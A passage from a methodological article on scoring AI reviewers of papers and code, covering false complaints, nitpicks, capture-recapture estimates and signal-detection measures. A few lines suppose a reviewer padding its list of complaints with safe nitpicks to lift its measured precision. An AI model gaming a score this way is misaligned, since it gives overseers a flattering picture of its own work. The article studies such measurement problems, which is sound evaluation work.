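Most complaints about the "clean" papers were not clearly false, so a study that counted them all as false alarms would have been badly wrong. The shares judged false may still somewhat underestimate how many complaints were spurious, because ambiguous complaints don't count as false and the judges never saw the tentative ones.

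Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. For the systems built on leading models, taken together, 30% of mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of the false complaints in both fields. A 471-word prompt that mainly specified which kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's hit rate on astrophysics to 68.9%, but it also raised the share of its complaints that were false to 17.1%. Across the models, most of the extra false complaints with this prompt were about mathematics.

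These figures depend on the adjudicator, though, which for mathematics was Skepthical's own mathematics module. If the module tends to misread certain equations, it will reject correct complaints about them. Its checks may also be biased towards Skepthical, since it is likely to accept complaints that it produced itself during the review. The comparison of false shares between Skepthical and the other systems is therefore less reliable than the comparison of hit rates.

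### False complaints per complaint and per paper

Zubeldia and colleagues call the false share a "false-positive rate", but it differs from the false-alarm rate F of signal detection theory. The false share is a proportion of complaints, while F is a proportion of clean items, so one can rise while the other falls.

On the 15 clean machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 were false, and 69 with the detailed prompt, of which nine were false. The false share rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, even though the number of false complaints per paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The share rose because the detailed prompt roughly halved the complaints about general issues, which are rarely wrong, and so lowered the total. GPT-5.5 also found many more of the planted errors with the detailed prompt. The difference between 12 and nine false complaints is small enough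 to be chance, but the higher false share is no reason to prefer the one-sentence prompt.

Neither figure gives F. If a paper counts as a false alarm when it receives at least one false complaint, 12 false complaints could mean anything from one paper in 15 (7%) to 12 papers in 15 (80%), depending on how they are spread. If they fall on papers at random, about 55% of papers would get at least one. The same calculation gives about 45% for the nine false complaints under the detailed prompt. Researchers have to report results for each paper to show the real figure. Reporting the number of false complaints per clean paper also helps, because that number doesn't improve when a reviewer pads the list with safe complaints.

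### When the adjudicator is wrong

Judging whether a complaint is true is harder than judging whether it matches a planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the correlation between any two of their AI judges was 0.90 to 0.93 for matching, but 0.32 to 0.58 for deciding whether a general complaint about a clean paper was false. Judges have a record to compare the complaint with when matching, but in the other task they have to work out the truth themselves.

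The human check in that study covered only matching, the easier task. One of the researchers repeated 132 matching decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a find that the researcher rejected. Nobody repeated the verdicts on false complaints in this way.

The formula for matcher error also works for adjudicators, with P as the true precision, a as the chance that the adjudicator confirms a correct complaint, and b as the chance that it confirms a spurious one:

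observed P = aP + b(1 − P)

Suppose an adjudicator confirms 95% of correct complaints but also 40% of spurious ones, because they sound plausible. A reviewer with a true precision of 90% would still have a measured precision of about 90%, but one with a true precision of 60% would have a measured precision of 73%, which is 13 points too high.

Researchers can estimate b by giving the adjudicator complaints they know are false. Kwon took 12 complaints that seemed correct and made each one false by changing its location, altering a number or describing the clean version of the file as if it were the faulty one. The adjudicator, a language model small enough to run locally, rejected all 12. It also accepted 11 of 12 unaltered complaints and abstained on the other.

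This is a good idea, but the test was too small and too easy to settle much. Six of the false complaints stated that the code was correct, so the model could reject them as complaints without reading the file. Although the model rejected all 12 false complaints, its true chance of accepting one could still be as high as about 25%. The same model had already accepted the unaltered complaints, so accepting them again shows only that it is consistent. A better test would use complaints that experts had judged independently, including spurious ones that real reviewers made.

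### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Adjudication can show that a reviewer found nine genuine unplanted flaws, but not how many there were to find. One way to estimate the total is to compare two reviewers. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, discusses a formula that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then the total number of errors e is roughly

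e ≈ ab/c

The second proofreader found a share b/e of all the errors. If the two work independently, the second should also have found about that share of the first proofreader's errors, so c/a ≈ b/e. Rearranging gives the formula. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones they catch the next time.

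Suppose a second reviewer of the paper in the earlier example finds eight genuine unplanted flaws, six of which are among the first reviewer's nine. The estimated total is 9 × 8/6 = 12 flaws. The reviewers found 11 between them, so about one remains. The first reviewer's hit rate on unplanted flaws is then 9/12, or 75%, compared with 63% on the planted ones. This comparison is useful because nobody knows how well planted errors represent the errors in real papers, which Litvak considers the most important limitation of the 100-error benchmark.

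Only genuine flaws should go into the formula. If the adjudicator wrongly accepted three spurious complaints from each reviewer, and none of these matched, the estimate would be 12 × 11/6 = 22 instead of 12.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the reviewers find flaws independently. In practice, both tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If a paper has ten easy flaws that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones with a 10% chance, each reviewer finds ten flaws on average, and both find about 8.2 of the same ones. The estimate is then (10 × 10)/8.2, or about 12, when there are really 20.

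Planted errors provide a test of the method because their true total is known. In the runs Song used for the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64/35, or about 102, which is a third too low. For the two Claude sessions that together found 64 errors, it gives fewer than 80. Adding a third model to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the number found only from 85 to 87, even though 63 errors remained.

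Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report the same tendency among people inspecting software in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. The assumptions do not fully hold, so the method underestimates the faults that remain. For AI reviewers, the size of the problem depends on which two are paired. Zubeldia and colleagues found that correlations between different systems' finds ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54 across the planted errors in astrophysics. But for errors in citations and numbers, Skepthical and the coding agent Claude Code with the detailed prompt had a correlation of only about 0.04, so the formula should work fairly well for that pair on those types of error. Researchers could use the planted errors to choose a pair of reviewers who are close to independent, then apply the formula to the flaws that nobody planted, provided that the two kinds of flaw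 are alike in this respect.

More elaborate models drop the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models into four types, according to whether they allow for flaws that differ in how easy they are to find, reviewers who differ in how good they are at finding them, both or neither. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommend a model that allows for differences between flaws, used with a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of flaws found by at least one reviewer and adds (k − 1)/k times the number found by exactly one, where k is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 17 flaws in total, and eight of these were found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 17 + (3/4 × 8) = 23.

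This requires more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four. It also makes careful adjudication more important, because a spurious complaint is likely to come from only one reviewer, and each such complaint raises the jackknife's estimate of how many flaws remain.

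## Telling nitpicks from invented problems

Graders have to judge both whether a complaint is true and whether it matters for the purpose at hand. A false complaint is spurious, even if the alleged problem would have been trivial. A true complaint that doesn't matter is a nitpick. For example, a reviewer might correctly report a misspelled word in a paper, but that doesn't help an editor decide whether to publish the paper.

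Studies often count nitpicks and invented problems together. McAleese and colleagues asked raters about them in separate questions but combined the answers in their results. You can't tell from a combined figure whether a critic misjudges what readers care about or makes problems up.

### Hard cases

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer they trained at OpenAI. Their example of a nitpick is a correct complaint about a typo in a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores) in someone's personal research notebook. They suggest that such a complaint could be worse than none because reading it takes time. The same typo could matter in the instructions for a public tool, where it might lead users to type the wrong command.

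Edge cases are harder, and graders have to judge them by what the reviewer actually claimed. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, without mentioning empty lists, and the submitted function crashes on one. A reviewer who writes "this crashes on an empty list" is right, though the complaint is a nitpick if the program will never produce an empty list. It would be wrong to write "this violates the specification", because the specification has no rule about empty lists.

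The same distinction applies to inefficient code. In *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues (2007) show a piece of Sun's Java code that builds a long string by adding one character at a time, so the running time grows with the square of the length. This criticism is true, but it is a nitpick if the strings are short and nobody has set a speed requirement. In that case, claiming that the code is too slow to meet its requirements would be spurious.

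Some complaints attach a false consequence to a true observation. In one of McAleese and colleagues' samples, the critic correctly noted that a function opened files only for reading, but wrongly warned that this could create security vulnerabilities. It seems better to call this complaint spurious, because a reader would act on the alleged danger. A grader who looks only at the observation would call it a nitpick.

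### One list, four scores

Ayewah and colleagues provide a real list to score. They examined 379 warnings about Sun's Java 6 from FindBugs, a static analysis program, which looks for suspicious patterns in Java code without running it. Five were mistakes by FindBugs, 160 were trivial, 176 seemed to affect what the software did, and 38 were serious, meaning that a piece of code would clearly fail to do its job.

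One of the trivial warnings concerned a check for byte values above 128. Java bytes only go up to 127, so the check can never succeed, and FindBugs was right to flag it. But another check on the same line happens to catch the characters this one was meant to catch, so the software works. Ayewah and colleagues think static analysis produces many such warnings because the tools flag odd code without information about its purpose, and such code often works.

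The table shows four ways to score the list. In the last row, a serious problem earns 1 point, a problem with some effect earns 0.5, a trivial one earns 0.1, and a mistaken warning earns 0.

| Treatment of the 160 trivial warnings | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 374/379 | 99% |
| Count as false | 214/379 | 56% |
| Leave out | 214/219 | 98% |
| Weight by severity | (38 + 88 + 16)/379 | 37% |

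The rules also reward different behaviour. Suppose a reviewer makes ten complaints, five serious and five spurious, for a precision of 50%. If the reviewer then adds ten nitpicks, precision rises to 75% if nitpicks count as correct, falls to 25% if they count as false, and stays at 50% if the scorer leaves them out. With the severity weights it falls to 30%. A researcher who wants to know how often a reviewer invents problems can count nitpicks as correct, as long as the reviewer isn't padding the list with them. Counting nitpicks as false or giving them a low weight makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether the reviews are worth reading. Publishing separate counts of serious complaints, nitpicks and spurious complaints lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

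Whether trivial warnings count as correct or false can reverse a comparison. Ayewah and colleagues also report 1,127 FindBugs warnings about Google's code, of which they judged 193 impossible, 127 trivial and 807 real defects. If trivial warnings count as correct, FindBugs is more precise on Sun's code (99%) than on Google's (83%). If they count as false, it is less precise on Sun's code (56%) than on Google's (72%).

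Part of this reversal comes from differences in labeling. For Sun's code, the trivial group included warnings about situations that could never arise, while for Google's code these went into the "impossible" group. A warning that a variable might be empty is spurious if the variable can't be empty. So Sun's code probably got more than five spurious warnings, but the published categories don't show how many more.

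### Severity weights

Using weights avoids drawing a sharp line between nitpicks and real problems, but someone has to choose the weights. Raising the weight of a trivial warning from 0.1 to 0.3 would lift the score in the table from 37% to 46%.

Adding up severity scores instead of averaging them creates a different problem, because it favors long lists. Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, compared four ways of finding problems in a software interface. They told evaluators to report anything that made the software harder to use, even a misspelled word. The researchers then removed reports that came from an evaluator's misunderstanding (10 of 268), along with some others that were not about the product, and merged duplicates. Seven raters scored the remaining 206 problems from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical). It makes sense to remove mistaken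 reports before rating severity, because a problem that doesn't exist has no severity to rate.

Four specialists who inspected the interface found 105 of the problems, and a test with six users found 31. Jeffries and colleagues valued each method by the sum of its severity scores, which gave the specialists 433 points and the user test 133. (These totals seem to include duplicates, since 105 problems at the specialists' average severity of 3.59 would come to only 377.) But when Jeffries and colleagues divided all the problems into thirds by severity, the specialists had found 28 of the most severe problems and the user test 18, a lead of about 1.5 to 1, compared with more than 3 to 1 in points. The specialists had also found 52 of the least severe problems, compared with two for the user test, and each of these added at least a point to their total.

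### Counting ignored warnings as false

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), which describes Google's system for showing warnings to programmers, goes further. It defines an **effective false positive** as any report that the user chooses not to act on, whether or not the report is correct. This includes a correct warning that a programmer ignores, but not a mistaken one if the programmer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

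This definition is used because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time, whether or not its warnings are true. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing.

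This is a good measure of whether a tool is useful at work, but it's a poor guide to whether the tool's complaints are true or important, because people also ignore warnings for other reasons. One of Google's checks flagged calls to a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, a programmer reported that the check was wrong, though it was right every time. The reports stopped when the team reworded the message to say which placeholder the function accepts.

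The age of the code also matters. At Google, the FindBugs warnings that programmers had fixed were five months old on average, compared with nine months for those still open. Ayewah and colleagues suggest that people trust old code more and that the programmers who wrote it have often moved to other projects. The same warning could therefore be an effective false positive in old code but useful in new code.

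Google allows checks shown during code review an effective false-positive rate of up to 10%. It estimates this rate from clicks on two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". In 2018, programmers clicked the first over 5,000 times a day and the second 250 times, or about 5% "Not useful". Warnings that programmers ignore without clicking don't affect this figure, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of their reviewer's comments, and the remaining 47% or so includes comments they ignore.

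Usability research has a similar ambiguity. *Sale Must End* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2002) counts a predicted problem as a false alarm if it doesn't turn up among real users' problems. In its example, a status bar shows a misleading message that nobody reads. An evaluator who calls the message misleading is right about a trivial flaw, but would be wrong to predict that it will mislead users.

A predicted problem might also fail to turn up because the test never gave users a chance to run into it. *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment* (Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, 2004) deals with this by designing tasks around the predictions. One prediction was that PowerPoint users would find the small toolbar buttons hard to tell apart, so the tasks required them to use those buttons. If nobody has trouble, the researchers can be fairly confident that the prediction was false.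 Such a test can check claims about users, but it can't show whether the message in the status bar is accurate.

### Setting the threshold before scoring

Researchers should decide what counts as important before they see the complaints. On the list of 379 warnings, precision is 99% if every true warning counts, 56% if a warning must affect what the software does, and 10% if it must be serious. Someone who chose a standard after seeing the results could make the tool look excellent or useless, perhaps without meaning to.

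Researchers should also publish their threshold for counting a report as false. A comparison of bug-finding tools by Wagner and colleagues counted a warning as false unless a developer thought the defect could cause significant misbehaviour. The paper didn't make this clear, and Ayewah and colleagues learned it only by asking.

A threshold works best as a question about consequences, such as "Would the author have to fix this before release?", with examples on both sides of the line. "Is this a significant problem?" leaves each grader to imagine a different reader and a different use. The setting seems to matter a lot. In Google's surveys, programmers who met certain errors while compiling new code called 74% of them real problems, while those who received a fix for the same types of error in finished code called only 21% real problems. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in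 severity, because testing and review had probably already removed the worst errors from the finished code.

Graders disagree about how important a problem is, even when they see the same material. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched the same recordings of people using software and found 93 problems between them. Each then picked the ten most severe from the full set. No problem was on all four lists, and only 11 were on more than one. If the evaluators had picked at random, about six problems would have been on more than one list, so they agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

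McAleese and colleagues also found that raters agreed less about whether a critique contained nitpicks than about whether it included a known bug. Raters had no written record to consult when judging nitpicks, so they had to rely on their own sense of what matters.

Wording can influence graders too. In Jeffries and colleagues' study, problems from the user test had the highest average severity. The tester had used phrases like "users had trouble", which may have raised the scores by showing that the report was based on evidence. Rewriting complaints in neutral language before grading would reduce this effect, and would also help with AI reviewers that call everything critical. Some complaints need their own category because calling them true or spurious would be arbitrary. For example, one evaluator suggested that animation would show a hierarchy of folders better than a tree diagram, which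 Jeffries and colleagues treated as closer to a matter of taste.

### Why AI reviewers reject correct code

Separating truth from importance helps explain a common fault in AI code reviewers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether code met its requirement, using over 700 small programming tasks that each had a correct and a buggy solution. The models saw the task description and the code but couldn't run anything. With one prompt, they had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to explain the answer, and with the longest, they had to give an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

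The table shows the results for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that supplied most of the tasks. (Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a "false negative". In the terms of error detection it is a false alarm.)

| Model | Correct code rejected: yes/no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code rejected: yes/no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
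| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 96.3% | almost 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

All five models rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. They also caught slightly more bugs, but this looks like a change of criterion. Claude's d′ was about 1.29 with both prompts, and Gemini's went from 1.66 to 1.69. Llama's fell from 1.14 to 0.89, and Mistral's from 1.34 to 1.06. One possible reason for the extra rejections is that asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation probably couldn't have improved the verdict.

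The size of the effect is uncertain for some models. When Jin and Chen reused the longest prompt as the baseline for a later experiment, Gemini rejected 30.1% of the correct MBPP solutions, fewer than with the yes/no prompt. GPT-4o rejected 88.7%, so its large increase held up. Most of these models were old or small when the study appeared, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main reason.

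| Reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| Added requirement: the code breaks a rule that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| Boundary error: the code is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% |
| Misread specification: the code fails a requirement that the model misunderstood | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | 12.8% |

The "other" reasons include performance nitpicks, where the model rejects code for being slow although the task sets no speed requirement, and precision errors, where it objects to rounding that the task doesn't restrict. These complaints may describe the code accurately, but rejecting the code because of them is still a false alarm. An imagined runtime error, where the model predicts a crash without evidence, is spurious. The category of overthought edge cases can include both nitpicks and false claims. A complaint about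 an unusual input that the task leaves open may be a nitpick, but a complaint that the code fails on an input it already handles is false.

Nitpicks were rare, so these models mostly rejected good code for faults it didn't have, and telling them to ignore style and speed would do little to reduce the false alarms. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because the task descriptions are short and the reference solution sometimes follows only one of several valid readings. But even if every added requirement and every misread specification were a fair reading of the task, that would explain only about a quarter of the rejections.

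Jin and Chen tried to filter out the spurious rejections by running the code. When a model rejected a solution and offered a corrected version, a program ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The program overturned the rejection if the original passed and the "correction" either behaved identically or failed. On MBPP, this cut the average share of correct code rejected from 69.0% to 28.9%, while the share of buggy code accepted changed by less than one percentage point for each model. The filter would probably work less well elsewhere, because the benchmark's tests are close to an answer key and most code under review has no such tests.

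They also suggest requiring a reviewer who rejects code to cite the exact requirement it breaks and give an input that produces the wrong output. A grader can run the input to see whether the complaint is true, and read the requirement to see whether the task asked for a different output.

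## Choosing a sensitivity measure for accept-or-reject verdicts

Many formulas combine a rater's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F into one score, and the choice of formula can change which rater scores higher. For example, rater A (H = 60%, F = 10%) scores higher than rater B (H = 80%, F = 40%) on d′, but lower on some other measures.

| Measure | Formula | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 1.53 | 1.09 |
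| AUC, estimated from d′ | Φ(d′/√2) | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| A′ | ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)] | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| F1, half the items flawed | 2PH / (P + H) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| F1, one item in ten flawed | 2PH / (P + H) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| d-sub-a (dₐ), with s = 0.8 | √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)] | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| dₐ, with s = 0.5 | √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)] | 1.13 | 1.22 |

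Φ reverses z, turning a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. P is precision, here the share of rejected items that are flawed. The ratio s compares how much the evidence varies among clean items with how much it varies among flawed ones.

If one rater has more hits and fewer false alarms than another, all of these measures rank that rater higher. The choice of measure matters when the rater with more hits also has more false alarms, as B does.

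### Moving the criterion

As a rater's criterion moves from very strict to very lenient, the hit rate plotted against the false-alarm rate traces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The rater's observed rates are one point on this curve, the operating point. A sensitivity measure should give every point on the curve the same score, since only the criterion differs between them. Each formula does this only for curves of a certain shape, which is why Swets argued that no approach to such data is model-free.

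Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. If half the items are flawed, it equals the ordinary percentage of correct verdicts. It looks like a plain count with no theory behind it, but it stays constant only along straight lines on which each extra point of false alarms brings one extra point of hits. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, describe a model that produces such lines. The rater either recognises for certain whether an item is flawed or has no information and guesses. If the rater recognises a share p of the items and rejects a share g of the rest, then

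H = p + (1 − p)g

F = (1 − p)g

Subtracting gives p = H − F. On this model, A recognises 50% of the items and rejects a fifth of the others, while B recognises 40% and rejects two thirds of the others. The model could fairly describe checking a citation, where the source either exists or doesn't, but it seems a poor fit for judging an argument that looks slightly wrong.

The next table shows what would happen to A's scores if the equal-variance bell-curve model were correct and A's criterion moved.

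| | H | F | d′ | A′ | Balanced accuracy | F1, half flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, very strict | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| A, as observed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A, more lenient | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| B, as observed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With a very strict criterion, A's balanced accuracy falls well below B's, and the measure A′ no longer distinguishes the two. Only d′ stays constant as the criterion changes, but that is because the table assumes the model behind d′. If the guessing model were correct, balanced accuracy would stay constant instead, and a rater with H − F = 0.5 would have a d′ of 1.77 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 1.35 at 25%.

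### The area under the curve, and A′

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item looks more suspicious to the rater than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, explain that AUC requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed, because it equals the proportion of correct choices an unbiased rater would make between one flawed and one clean item.

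Researchers can instead show the rater one flawed and one clean item and ask which is flawed. The percentage correct then estimates the AUC directly, and the rater's readiness to object has no effect on it. The clean item shouldn't be the unflawed version of the same text, because the rater could then see where the two differ and examine only that passage, which nobody can do in ordinary reviewing.

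The AUC leaves out where on the curve the rater operates, so it doesn't show whether the rater objects too often. It also gives weight to false-alarm rates that no employer would tolerate. If two curves cross, the rater with the larger area can be the worse one at the false-alarm rate that matters.

A bigger difficulty for verdicts is that the AUC needs the whole curve, and a study often has only one point. Pollack and Norman proposed A′ in 1964 to estimate the area from that point alone. A curve of the usual shape rises less and less steeply. The smallest area it could have is the area under two straight lines that join the point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. This area equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.75 for A. The curve could also bulge above these lines, into a triangle on either side of the point. A′ adds half the combined area of the two triangles, which brings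 A to 0.85.

A′ was meant to be a compromise between the smallest and largest possible areas under the curve, but Rhodes and colleagues note that it does not achieve this. A curve that fills one triangle can't enter the other without bending the wrong way. The largest possible area is 0.92 for A and 0.84 for B, so the midpoints are about 0.84 and 0.77.

These limits also show that one pair of rates is weak evidence about the rest of the curve. A's area could be from 0.75 to 0.92, and B's from 0.70 to 0.84. If A's curve consisted of the two straight lines, A would catch only 73% of flawed items at a false-alarm rate of 40%, while B catches 80% at that rate.

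Many researchers have used A′ because they believed it made no assumptions. Macmillan and Creelman sampled 40 of the 403 articles that cited the papers behind A′ and a companion measure of bias. In 25 of the 28 that applied the measures to data, the researchers gave this reason. Rhodes and colleagues credit Pastore and colleagues (2003) with observing that people turned to such measures because they worried about the assumptions of signal detection theory.

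Those worries apply to A′ too, as Pastore and colleagues argued and Macmillan and Creelman show. Holding A′ constant and solving for H gives a curve, as it does for d′. When sensitivity is low, this curve is close to the one for logistic distributions, which look much like normal distributions, but when sensitivity is high, it is close to the straight line of the guessing model. So anyone who uses A′ to compare raters with different criteria assumes that the distribution of the evidence changes shape as raters improve, which no current theory of detection proposes. Pollack and Norman derived the formula without starting from any distribution, but it implies one anyway.

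Software can also cause confusion by reporting an "AUC" computed only from accept-or-reject verdicts. It usually joins the single point to the corners with straight lines, so the area under them equals balanced accuracy.

### F1 depends on how many items are flawed

F1 combines precision and the hit rate in a way that pulls the score towards the lower of the two. In counts, it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

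The F1 formula does not include correct rejections. F1 is therefore usable for lists of complaints, where nobody can count correct rejections, but for verdicts it omits them even though the study has the count.

The table shows why A and B swap ranks. Each rater's hit and false-alarm rates stay fixed on 1,000 items, and only the number of flawed items changes.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
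|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 500 flawed | 300 | 200 | 50 | 86% | 0.71 |
| B, 500 flawed | 400 | 100 | 200 | 67% | 0.73 |
| A, 100 flawed | 60 | 40 | 90 | 40% | 0.48 |
| B, 100 flawed | 80 | 20 | 360 | 18% | 0.30 |

When half the items are flawed, B's 100 extra hits outweigh its 150 extra false alarms. When one in ten is flawed, B has only 20 more hits than A but 270 more false alarms. The two raters tie when about 44% of the items are flawed.

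Researchers choose the percentage of flawed items in a planted-error study. If most items are flawed, F1 favours raters who object more readily, and at the extreme it favours raters who can't tell flawed items from sound ones. Someone who rejects everything has an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are flawed, nearly as high as A's 0.71. When 80% are flawed, rejecting everything scores 0.89, compared with 0.74 for A and 0.84 for B.

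F1 also depends on which verdict counts as positive. The figures above count rejection as positive, but some studies of AI judges count acceptance instead. With half the items flawed, counting acceptance as positive gives A an F1 of 0.78 and B 0.67, which reverses the order again.

F1 still gives some idea of how useful a reviewer's rejections will be to someone who has to act on them, if it is calculated at the share of flawed items expected in real work. But it depends on sensitivity, criterion and prevalence together, so a higher F1 is not evidence of better detection.

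### Hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1

d′ has no finite value when the hit or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, which is common in small studies. For example, a rater with a true false-alarm rate of 10% will reject none of ten clean items about a third of the time.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions*, compares two common remedies. The 1/(2N) rule changes a rate only if it is 0 or 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to all four cells of the table of outcomes, whatever they contain:

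H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (clean items + 1)

Brown and White calculated the effects of a range of corrections and recommend adding a constant between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count when researchers can't run more trials. The log-linear rule is therefore a reasonable default.

However, the correction makes d′ depend heavily on the number of items. The raters' uncorrected rates are the same in every row of this table.

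| Items of each kind | d′ if H = 100%, F = 0% | d′ if H = 80%, F = 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 3.96 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 3.15 |
| 100 | 5.16 | 3.41 |
| 1,000 | 6.58 | 4.13 |

A reviewer with a d′ of 3.41 from 100 items of each kind has not necessarily done better than one with 2.44 from ten. Both reviewers caught 80% of the flaws and raised no false alarms. The larger study gives stronger evidence that the false-alarm rate is tiny, and the correction therefore produces a higher score. The estimated criterion also rises, from 0.47 with ten items of each kind to 0.87 with 100.

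The log-linear rule also changes ordinary scores slightly. If A's rates came from ten flawed and ten clean items, d′ would be 1.33 instead of 1.53. With 100 of each, it would be 1.51.

When rates are close to 0% or 100%, small differences in them can change d′ a lot, even without a correction. With Jin and Chen's longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of the correct code and almost 100% of the buggy code. Its d′ was 1.16 if "almost 100%" means 99%, but 1.92 if it means 99.9%. Researchers should give every rater the same number of items, publish the counts, and avoid items so easy that nearly everyone gets them right.

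### When flawed items vary more than clean ones

Planted errors could easily violate the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. An impossible total in a table gives very strong evidence of a flaw, while a small gap in an argument may give almost none. If clean items vary less, the curve for flawed items will be wider.

Put the clean peak at 0 with a width of 1, and the flawed peak at D with a width of 1/s. For a cutoff at k, z(F) = −k as before. The flawed peak is D − k above the cutoff, and dividing by the width gives z(H) = s(D − k). Combining the two,

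z(H) = sD + s·z(F)

So plotting z(H) against z(F) as the criterion moves gives a straight line with slope s. This plot is called the z-ROC. A slope of 1 means the curves are equally wide, and a slope below 1 means the flawed items vary more.

The measure dₐ is the distance between the peaks divided by an average of the two widths (the square root of the mean of their squares). Substituting from the equation above gives the formula in the first table, which reduces to d′ when s = 1. The measure still assumes bell curves and leaves out the criterion, and it fails if the estimate of s is poor.

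The slope can change who wins. With s = 0.8, A is still ahead of B, but with s = 0.5 B is ahead. At about 0.57 the two lie on the same ROC curve, which would mean that they are equally sensitive and differ only in how readily they object. (This assumes that the same slope applies to both.)

The same check applies to Jin and Chen's results. Llama's d′ falls from 1.14 to 0.89 with the longest prompt, but this may not be a loss of sensitivity, since a slope of 0.53 would put both results on a single curve. Mistral's fall from 1.34 to 1.06 is harder to explain this way because it would require a slope of about 0.24.

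One hit rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to determine the slope, because they give one equation with two unknowns, s and D. Confidence ratings provide more pairs of rates. Suppose a rater judges 100 flawed and 100 clean items on a four-step scale.

| | Surely flawed | Probably flawed | Probably fine | Surely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 42 | 18 | 16 | 24 |
| Clean items | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 |

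Counting only "surely flawed" as a rejection gives the rates for a strict criterion. Also counting "probably flawed" gives the rates for a middle criterion, which here match A's. Counting "probably fine" as well gives the rates for a lenient criterion.

| Criterion | H | F | d′ | dₐ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 1.23 | 0.85 |
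| Lenient | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.82 |

The three points lie almost on a straight z-ROC line with a slope of 0.59. Although one rater produced all these judgements, d′ drops by a third between the strict and lenient criteria. A study that compared this rater under "be careful" and "be thorough" instructions could easily report a difference in ability that doesn't exist.

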